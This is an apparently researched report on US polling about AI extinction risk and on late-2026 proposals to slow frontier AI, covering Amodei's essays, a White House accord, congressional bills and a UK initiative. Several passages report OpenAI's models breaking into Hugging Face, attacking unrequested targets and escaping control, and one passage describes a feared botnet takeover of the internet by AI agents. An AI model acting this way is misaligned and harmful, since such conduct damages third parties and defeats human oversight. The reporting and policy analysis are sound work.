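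People may also have become more worried about extinction because their opinion of AI in general was getting worse. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, far too large a change to be due to chance. Between March and June 2025, people also became more worried about deepfakes, dependence on technology and the loss of face-to-face contact. A respondent who dislikes AI may express this by choosing "somewhat concerned" for whatever harm the pollster names. But the share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025.

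### What other pollsters found

Other organisations have repeated different questions about AI, and the trends do not all match.

| Question | Earlier results | Latest result | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 37% in 2021, 52% in 2023 | 52%, June 2026 | Jumped, then flat |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39%, 2026 | Fell, then rose |
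| Gallup: trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 31% in 2025 | 27%, 2026 | Slipped |
| Pew: fewer jobs within 20 years | 64% in 2024 | 71%, June 2026 | Rose |
| Gallup: fewer jobs within 10 years | 73% in 2025 | 79%, 2026 | Rose |
| Quinnipiac: fewer job opportunities | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 | Rose |
| YouGov: workers worried about losing their own job, hours or pay | 35%, July 2023 | 36%, April 2026 | Flat |

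The Pew series is the most reliable of these because Pew uses a large probability panel. Its 2026 poll had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who are more concerned than excited rose 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 polls, as ChatGPT spread, and has stayed within 2 points of its 2023 level since.

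Overall concern stayed flat, but it moved in opposite directions in different age groups. From 2023 to 2026 it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64, according to McClain and Park (2026), *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) also found the largest change among young adults. The share of them who said AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

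Concern fell after 2023 and then rose again in both Gallup's question about harm and good and YouGov's question about extinction, which makes it less likely that the dip was a quirk of YouGov's panel. Pew's measure did not dip, perhaps because someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 could become terrified or merely uneasy without changing their answer.

Trust in companies' use of AI is a weaker sign of what people think about AI itself. It fell only slightly, from 31% to 27%, and Gallup notes that it was still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good, by contrast, was about the same in 2026 as in 2023.

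All three pollsters that repeated a question about AI's effect on the number of jobs found more pessimism in 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) reported the largest rise, 14 points in a year. But the workers YouGov polled were no more worried about their own jobs than workers were three years earlier. People seem to expect AI to take other people's jobs rather than their own, which may limit how much they demand of politicians.

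In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, adults who expected harm from AI also outnumbered those who expected good. According to Quinnipiac University's release, 80% were concerned about AI and 35% were excited, which adds up to more than 100% because people could be both. Pew asks people to weigh the two feelings against each other, so its 52% does not contradict Quinnipiac's 80%. Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that answer in 2026.

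Far fewer pollsters have asked about the pace of AI development, the question most relevant to a slowdown. The Sentience Institute, a research group, did so in its 2023 AIMS survey of attitudes to AI. It found that 49% of American adults thought development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, and under 3% thought it was too slow.

Differences by age are the clearest sign that these questions do not all measure the same fear. In Pew's 2023 poll, concern about AI in daily life was highest among people 65 and over, at 61%, and was 42% among those under 30. But when YouGov asked in April 2023 about AI ending humanity, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. Young adults were also more likely to expect humanity to end within a decade from any cause. Part of the age gap in YouGov's poll could be an error, because opt-in panels are least accurate for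 people under 30.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, describes a gap in this worry between liberals and conservatives that barely existed in 2023.

### Concerned, likely or near the top of the list

In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about nine threats that could end the human race, and AI ranked fifth. Two thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, the same share about a world war, and just over half about a pandemic or climate change. A quarter were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion. Respondents can say they are concerned about aliens or AI without giving anything up. One in ten were concerned about all nine threats, and some of them may have been like the respondents Pew found in opt-in samples who say yes to nearly everything.

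Other ways of asking produce much lower figures for AI.

| What people had to say about AI | Pollster and date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They are concerned that it will end the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 46% |
| It is at least somewhat likely to do so | YouGov, April 2023 | 44% |
| It is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% |
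| The same within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% |
| It is one of the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |
| It is the likeliest of five causes | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% |

Asking about likelihood instead of concern made little difference in YouGov's own poll, but a different poll that also set a time limit got a much lower figure. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023), by Rethink Priorities, a research group that studies AI risk among other subjects, reports that only about one in five adults polled in the same month thought extinction from AI within 50 years was at least moderately likely. The time limit may not account for the whole difference, because "moderately likely" is a slightly higher bar than "somewhat likely".

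The figure falls further when people can choose only some of the possible causes. When Rethink Priorities asked respondents to choose the most likely of five causes of extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. In August 2025 YouGov let people choose up to three causes from a longer list, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 16% AI, which came just ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis. Only 2% chose alien invasion, which had concerned a quarter of people in 2023. In YouGov's poll two months earlier, 43% said they were concerned about AI, so most of the people who say they are concerned probably don't consider it one of the main dangers.

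Naming a cause also makes extinction seem more worrying. Early in the second poll of April 2023, before mentioning any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the human race ending. 43% were concerned, compared with the 66% who were then concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. This is illogical, since the general question covers every cause. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story seems more probable than the broad category it belongs to. Similarly, in early 2026 only 41% told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, though nuclear weapons and AI are both technologies.

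None of these figures is the definitive measure of public fear. A ranking of dangers comes closest to the choice politicians face, because they must divide limited time and money among those dangers. But AI's share can fall merely because people have become more afraid of war.

Americans may worry more about losing control of AI than about extinction. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 57% were very concerned that AI would reduce human oversight of decisions, compared with 18% who were very concerned about the end of the human race. More people were very concerned about deepfakes than about either. The phrase "a decline of human oversight" is broad, though, and covers a bank that lets software refuse a loan as well as a system nobody can switch off.

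The same poll suggests that few people connect extinction with rapid progress in AI. YouGov asked how AI compares with professionals at various tasks now and how it will compare in ten years. On scientific research, 26% thought AI was already better, and 28% thought it would be by 2036. For software, the figures were 34% and 37%. Most Americans, including many who were worried, apparently did not expect the rapid progress that researchers who fear catastrophe usually predict. Events could change that expectation more easily than they could change general unease about AI.

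### Support for a pause

In the first polls on a pause, a large majority supported it. In the poll of 3 April 2023, 69% favoured a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development" and 13% opposed it. The question said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. It described their fears but included no objections.

A few days later, YouGov tested whether the wording mattered by randomly giving each respondent one of three versions of the question. The version with no arguments got 57% support and 22% opposition. The original wording got 61% and 19%. A version that added the critics' case, that the letter exaggerated the risks and threatened enormous benefits, got 60% and 20%. YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect.

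That conclusion is reliable only for large effects. Each version went to about 333 people, so two versions would have to differ by more than 7 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The biggest difference was between two polls with the same wording, 69% in the first and 61% in the second. The letter was more recent news when YouGov ran the first poll. In the second, people had already answered questions about the end of humanity, which might have been expected to raise support for a pause.

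Rethink Priorities asked a more neutral question and found that 51% supported a brief pause and 25% opposed it. Across all versions of the question, support ranged from about half the public to two thirds and was always at least twice as high as opposition.

The pause that people supported was modest. YouGov described a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and none of its versions of the question mentioned China or said who would enforce the pause. Americans had supported the nuclear freeze by similar margins while most had not formed a view of the president's actual arms policy. A poll about a halt of several years, with inspectors in data centres and a real chance of China catching up, would better measure support for a slowdown that would substantially affect timelines.

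### Polls that advocates pay for

Some of the most alarming figures come from groups that want stricter rules. In the summer of 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, commissioned a YouGov poll in which 86% of registered voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event and 76% thought it could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a short item from a Florida radio station, gave matching figures for Democrats and Republicans but credited them only to YouGov, without mentioning who had paid for the poll.

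Without falsifying anything, a sponsor can get a striking result by choosing a statement that is easy to accept. Many people who think extinction very unlikely would still agree that AI "could eventually" pose a threat, which helps to explain why the institute's 76% is so far above the 44% who told YouGov that spring that AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity. A sponsor can also publish only the questions with favorable results. Omitting questions is not suspicious in itself, since YouGov withheld 55 from its own April 2026 survey, but a sponsor with a cause has more reason to be selective.

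Advocates' polls can be checked against polls by organizations with no stake in the result. YouGov's own poll of April 2026 supports the advocates' claim that the public wants more regulation. In that poll, 48% wanted AI to be much more regulated, another 27% wanted somewhat more regulation, and only 4% wanted less. YouGov did not tell people what the rules would contain, so this majority includes people who want labels on fake videos and people who want a halt to AI training.

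Opinion was much less settled on who should write the rules. When asked whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, 31% of respondents were in favour, 40% were against and 30% were not sure. With so many people undecided, a poll sponsor on either side of the preemption debate could probably get a favourable result by first explaining the issue in its own terms.

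## September to December 2026: calls for a slowdown and the answer from Washington

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked Washington to help build tools that could later be used to slow AI development. In September the head of Anthropic said it was time to slow down, and the heads of rival companies agreed. The White House responded with a voluntary agreement. By December members of Congress had drafted bills that would let the government block dangerous models. One of the bills could also limit how fast models improve.

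### The week of 8 September

That week Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said the people building advanced AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance above 10% within ten years.

If the risk were the same every year, 10% over a decade would be about 1% a year. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, with no past cases to check it against. But his reply shows that Coxon was not alone at Anthropic in this view.

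Trent thinks such warnings are advertising, and calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. Warning that a product might end the world does make it sound powerful. But this explains an executive's essay better than a researcher's resignation, because someone who leaves gains less from making the company look impressive, though former employees often keep shares.

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all agreed. Agreeing did not require them to give anything up. Musk had also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, four months before he announced a new AI company.

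President Trump replied that critics raise things that "won't happen", whereas in 2016 President Obama had treated loss of control as too distant to plan for. Trump's answer is consistent with the export controls he had approved in June, because his officials had justified them by citing the danger from hackers and foreign armies. A sceptic could add that the warnings of 2023 had not come true, though the best-known of them set no date.

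Congress showed more interest but moved no faster. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties were already preparing a safety bill before Amodei's essay came out. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing party leaders for a vote on their own bill. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to introduce a third bill, which would require an AI "kill switch", but none of the Senate's AI bills had a timetable for a vote, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence".

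### What Amodei proposed

In June, Amodei wanted the government to require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September he also wanted companies to slow down.

One was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The other was the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's models had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents with similar aims could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

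That would put the danger between March and September 2027. Amodei offers this forecast as a worry rather than a calculation, but unlike most such warnings, it is specific enough for events to prove it wrong.

Amodei also explains why he did not support a slowdown in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little about the dangers from studying them. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes that an extra year or two for this work could greatly reduce the risk. His argument depends on companies spending the time on safety, so his first proposal is a way to check what they do.

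Under that proposal, every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as its employees. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Evaluators with this access might have noticed the Hugging Face break-in early, while the government's reviews of planned releases probably would not have.

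The second proposal is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this coordination would be legally difficult and need government support.

The third is a series of international agreements leading up to a speed limit on automated AI research. Proceeding in steps avoids one fault of the Baruch Plan, which would have made the Soviet Union reveal its resources at the start. But Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips. China would therefore be accepting limits while the United States kept its main advantage, which is much the same arrangement the Soviet Union objected to in 1946.

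### What companies did without a law

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The White House was considering whether to make the agreement legally binding, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine).

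Hashim and colleagues report that by early December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The deadline makes the accord somewhat firmer than the promises President Biden obtained in 2023. But Congress has not passed a law backing it, and an auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

Anthropic went further than the accord. It began working with embedded evaluators in the autumn, and on 30 November it promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model to make future models more capable. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according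 to Michael Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026).

| Measure | Done without a law | What Amodei wanted from government |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic let them in | Make other frontier companies do the same |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | 14 days, at Anthropic | 60 to 90 days, at every frontier company |
| Slower development | Anthropic postponed one training run | Support for common limits on the rate of progress |
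| Agreement with China | Outside the companies' power | Negotiate it and check compliance |

Anthropic's voluntary wait is short, at 14 days for each new generation of Claude. Häggström (2026), who wants development to stop altogether, writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the offer was so inadequate it left him almost speechless. He supposes, optimistically in his own view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

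Even that total is probably too high, because a company can continue its research with the previous model while it waits. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how progress might accelerate. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126.

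The delay is much shorter than the waits combined because the company keeps doing research with its old model during each wait. Suppose each new model lets a company do research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. In a 60-day wait, the company gets as much done with the old model as it would in 40 days with the new one, so it loses 20 days. Over six generations, the waits total 360 days and the company loses 120.

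Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. Between the two waits that Gould and Bostock tested, each extra day of waiting added about 1.9 days of delay. If that rate held for longer waits, a wait of about six months would delay superintelligence by a year.

Anthropic would achieve less by waiting alone, because its rivals could carry on. Investors did not seem to expect a wait to cost the company much. Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

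### The November plan and the charge of capture

Amodei announced the 14-day wait in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also set out principles for a federal law. He said the law should require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and let in embedded evaluators. Companies could not use a new frontier model to help develop the next one for 60 to 90 days. He also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He still opposed a general pause, which he thought was infeasible and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

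Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft called for limits on the same day. OpenAI's leaders said companies should prove their safety measures work before building more capable systems. David Sacks, who still advised Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning the industry would end up controlling its own regulator.

There is a good case for Sacks's view. Anthropic was ahead in the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and a leader benefits when nobody can move quickly. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Any detailed law would need technical advice, and much of the expertise is inside the AI companies. Trent complains that Anthropic would in effect control whoever enforces the rules.

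In September Sacks had also argued that companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), on the conservative opinion site The Patriot Post, says more bluntly that the companies want to suspend antitrust law so that they can "form a cartel". Officials have good reason to be suspicious of such a request from competitors.

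The best evidence that Amodei is not trying to capture his regulator is his position on state laws and liability. He wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not shield a company from liability. A company with that aim would probably seek a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on both points, even though he considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

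The waiting period might also hurt the leader more than its rivals. Anthropic's promise covers only models that advance the frontier. Under a law with the same scope, the leader would have to wait to use its new models, while a company that was catching up could use its own at once. A law that covered every large model would not have this effect, so who gained would depend partly on which models Congress chose to cover.

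Anthropic can slow down alone, as Sacks says, and it did so slightly, but it cannot make OpenAI or Google slow down. A joint slowdown would raise the antitrust problem, though the president could largely remove that problem without Congress. Sacks's argument is therefore stronger against a company that refuses to take any step by itself than against a law that would apply to all the companies.

The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason for government, rather than the companies, to choose the evaluators and set the limits. It is a weaker reason to have no law, because without one the companies control their own pace entirely. Noah (2026) takes roughly this position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, criticising Trump for rejecting regulation but warning against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Whether the companies support bills they did not write will be a better test of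 their motives.

Competition with China is another argument for Sacks's side. A delay of 126 days is about four months, and the AI Futures Project puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months. If Chinese companies kept their present speed, a 60-day wait could therefore use up between half and all of the lead. The project expects Chinese progress to slow when American progress does, so the real loss would probably be smaller. Amodei replies that the lead is big enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz lists three bills that Amodei supports for this purpose, including one on chip security.

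### Three federal proposals

By 4 December, members of Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the evaluation of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
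| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes, since every release of an advanced model needs approval | Yes, with emergency powers to halt a model |
| Limits on growth of capabilities | No | No | Yes, if CAISI decides to set them |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

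Between June and December, federal proposals moved away from overriding state laws. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte wanted to override them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act of July would have set uniform national standards to avoid what Ripon Advance called a patchwork of state rules. In September, Senate negotiators still wanted to combine preemption of state laws with a federal power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) explains in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. None of the three proposals in December would override stronger state laws.

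That change may have lost votes as well as gained them. Obernolte led the original FRONTIER Act but has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Preemption is the main thing that supporters of regulation could offer Republicans who worry about conflicting state rules. But some Republicans also want to protect states' powers. Maloy, the only Republican behind any of the three proposals, said the SAFE AI Act would leave room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

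Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would require safety plans and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office. The draft text followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, partly because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under that rule, OpenAI would probably have owed Hugging Face compensation. The prospect of lawsuits might make companies test their models more carefully before letting them act on their own, even if no official intervened.

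The SAFE AI Act could change AI timelines the most. Government evaluators would test a model before a company used it internally and before release. A slow or failed test could stop the model from helping to build its successor. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, and its limits on growth could slow even a company whose models all passed their tests.

But the draft allows CAISI to set those limits without requiring it to, so an administration that believed AI catastrophe "won't happen" could leave the power unused. Most of the measures would start 18 months after the law passed, so if it passed in June 2027, the limits would not begin until December 2028. By some of the AI Futures Project's estimates of when AI will fully automate coding, that would be too late for the period the limits are most meant to cover. The emergency powers would start sooner, but they are for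 dangerous models, not for setting a steady pace.

The MONITOR Act would be harder for an unwilling administration to ignore, because officials would have to decide on every release. It would affect timelines less, since it would not stop internal use. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official. The FRONTIER Act would probably change timelines least, because without binding standards a developer would have no fixed test to meet before continuing.

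None of the three is likely to pass soon. Any bill introduced in this Congress expires when the Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress, which should help the sponsors get hearings, but they would still need Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. AI safety also has to compete for Congress's time with other business, including other AI issues. In the first week of December, members spent several hearings questioning Nvidia's chief executive about whether the company's chips had reached China.

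### What Britain can do without Washington

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. In 2027 Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. It plans to use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office.

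The British government can do some of this without American help, including writing the text, bringing other countries together and setting up a shared way to report incidents. That work could save time if Washington later decided to negotiate limits. But the country holding the G20 presidency cannot compel other members to sign anything, and the United States signed the Bletchley Park declaration but not the one in Paris.

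The compact's independent checks would matter most inside American companies, where Britain has little authority. Google DeepMind is based in London, so a British law could cover some frontier research directly, although Google could move the work. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. Britain would therefore delay a law it could pass alone while it sought the international agreement, the step that most needs American consent.

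A compact could influence AI companies even if the United States did not sign it, provided its members required companies to make disclosures before selling in their markets. Like EU law, though, it would have weak control over models that companies use only internally. If the United States did sign, the compact's terms would be better evidence of how seriously it took the danger than the signature itself, because a general statement that humans should stay in control would not commit anyone to slowing down.

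### What was still missing

By December, supporters of federal action had a workable proposal, which they had lacked for most of the previous decade. The SAFE AI Act provides for a regulator, a way to inspect companies and a power to limit the growth of capabilities. No equivalent exists for an agreement with China, which would require inspectors to detect cheating by a state.

The calls for a slowdown also came from better-placed people than in 2023, though officials did not necessarily trust them more. The heads of the leading companies and some of their own researchers now agreed that development was too fast. But *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Washington was losing patience with AI's leaders by late October and describes them as a growing political liability. Unlike the atomic scientists who lobbied Congress in 1945, these executives had products to sell.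 The administration did listen to business leaders when they described a familiar danger. In June 2026 it had acted within a day of hearing from Amazon's chief executive about a hacking risk.

The Hugging Face incident was the right kind of visible event, because the AI itself had escaped control, but it was small. Amodei admitted that people could easily dismiss it, and Trump's reply suggests that it had not changed his mind. A more harmful incident might change it, but relying on one is a poor plan if humanity might not recover from the first serious loss of control.

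Cost explains much of what Washington was willing to do. Audits and evaluators cost large AI companies relatively little, and the White House accepted a voluntary version of them within three weeks of Amodei's essay. A limit on development might cost those companies and their investors far more. By early December, Trump had not supported such a limit and Congress had not voted on one.

The condition involving China had changed least. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop an accident from becoming a military crisis, but neither government could use it to check whether the other had slowed down.

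## American opinion since September 2026 and what moves it

The September warnings reached the public as well as Washington. Pollsters began asking about them the day after Dario Amodei published his essay, and by the end of the month large majorities said that AI might threaten humanity and was being developed too fast. Most of the questions were new, so it is hard to tell how much the warnings changed opinion. A clearer change is that liberals now worry about extinction from AI much more than conservatives do, though this probably began before the warnings.

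### What the September polls found

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% rated the risk of advanced AI eventually destroying humanity as "almost certain", 20% as significant and 26% as moderate, a total of 63%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

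If Public First used an opt-in panel, as most online pollsters do, the 17% is the least reliable of these figures, because careless answers distort small percentages most.

*Politico* also asked whether AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill everyone believe what they say. About half of respondents thought they did, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

Two more polls followed within a week. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Respondents were also optimistic about scientific advances. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" in a poll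 for *The Economist* on 18–21 September.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel on 24–28 September. Of these, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

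The margins of error for the AP-NORC poll (2.9 points) and the slightly smaller *Politico* poll (2.2 points) are calculated differently, so the lower figure does not make the *Politico* poll more precise. *Politico*'s margin is what a simple random sample of 2,064 people would have. NORC's margin also includes the error added by weighting the sample to match the population. With that error included, its 2,140 interviews are about as informative as a simple random sample of 1,140.

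About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China, which is President Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down. Respondents could rate every goal as important, so they didn't have to choose between human control and a lead over China.

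Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". When they had to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents harming it.

That preference matters for policy. People who mainly fear misuse might be satisfied with strong safeguards and limits on who can use a model, which is roughly what the administration imposed that summer, while people who fear the AI itself have more reason to want slower development. But people who fear misuse more may also fear the AI. Only 33% chose autonomous agents as the greater concern, so the 73% who worried about survival must have included many who were more concerned about misuse.

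The pollsters asked about the pace of AI in several ways, and the answers depend heavily on the choices people had.

| Poll | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Politico* | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue because of its benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated, and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
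| AP-NORC | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| Quinnipiac | Support or oppose independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% support, 9% oppose |

These results seem to conflict partly because the polls offered different options. *Politico* offered no option between pausing and carrying on, so people who wanted slower progress had to choose the option closer to their view or choose neither. When Quinnipiac offered a slowdown, it was the more popular of the two stricter options, and CBS found the same preference. Together, the polls suggest that about three in ten Americans want a halt until companies can show their models are safe, and that a larger group wants a slower pace.

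Supporters of regulation will probably quote the 86% figure most. Unlike many polls on AI, the question included a drawback ("slows down AI development"). But few respondents would notice that slowdown in their own lives, and some would welcome it. A question that mentioned falling share prices or Chinese models overtaking American ones would be a harder test.

### Whether the warnings changed minds

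Social scientists sometimes treat a sudden event as a natural experiment, comparing people it affected with similar people it did not. The warnings of September 2026 are poorly suited to this method because they were national news, so there was no large group of otherwise similar Americans who could not have heard them. Researchers are left with comparing poll answers from before and after the warnings, which works only if pollsters asked the same question both times.

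The best comparison over time is Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, which Quinnipiac described as little changed from its 30 March poll. Between the two polls, Anthropic revealed Mythos, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown.

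This is fairly good evidence that the warnings did not turn Americans against AI in general, but weak evidence about the fear of extinction, since a person could come to fear what AI might do in 2030 and still find it useful for planning meals. The total could also stay steady while groups moved in opposite directions, for example if Democrats became gloomier and Republicans more hopeful.

Other pollsters did report a rise. YouGov's headline that month described concerns as "rising quickly", and Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) appeared on 22 September. But a new high can come from a gradual rise as well as a sudden jump. Gallup, Quinnipiac and Pew had all found more pessimism about jobs before September, and a steady rise would have set a record that month even if Amodei had written nothing.

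Some polls can't safely be compared because their wording differs. In April 2026, 45% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race, including 18% who were very concerned. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. These figures therefore don't show that the warnings doubled the number of very worried people.

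The question YouGov (2023) introduced, however, is about AI actually ending the human race. Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially threaten" survival, which is much easier to agree with. In 2023, when the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether AI "could eventually" threaten humanity's existence, 76% agreed. Comparing Quinnipiac's 73% with that figure suggests no change in three years. Neither comparison is sound, and they lead to opposite conclusions.

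The pace of development is another example. The Sentience Institute found in 2023 that 49% of adults thought AI development was too fast, compared with 64% in AP-NORC's 2026 poll. But nearly a fifth of the 2023 respondents gave no opinion, compared with about 1% in 2026. Among people who gave one, the share saying "too fast" was about 60% in 2023 and 65% in 2026. Most of the apparent rise may be due to how each pollster handled people who were unsure.

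Even a perfectly matched pair of polls could not show that the warnings caused a change in opinion. Data centres had become prominent in major midterm races, as Ortutay and Sanders note, so campaigns were attacking AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. News outlets also reported on 16 September that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main break-in. If concern rose, the warnings, the incidents and the campaign could each have contributed, and they may have reinforced one another; Amodei, for example, cited the break-in.

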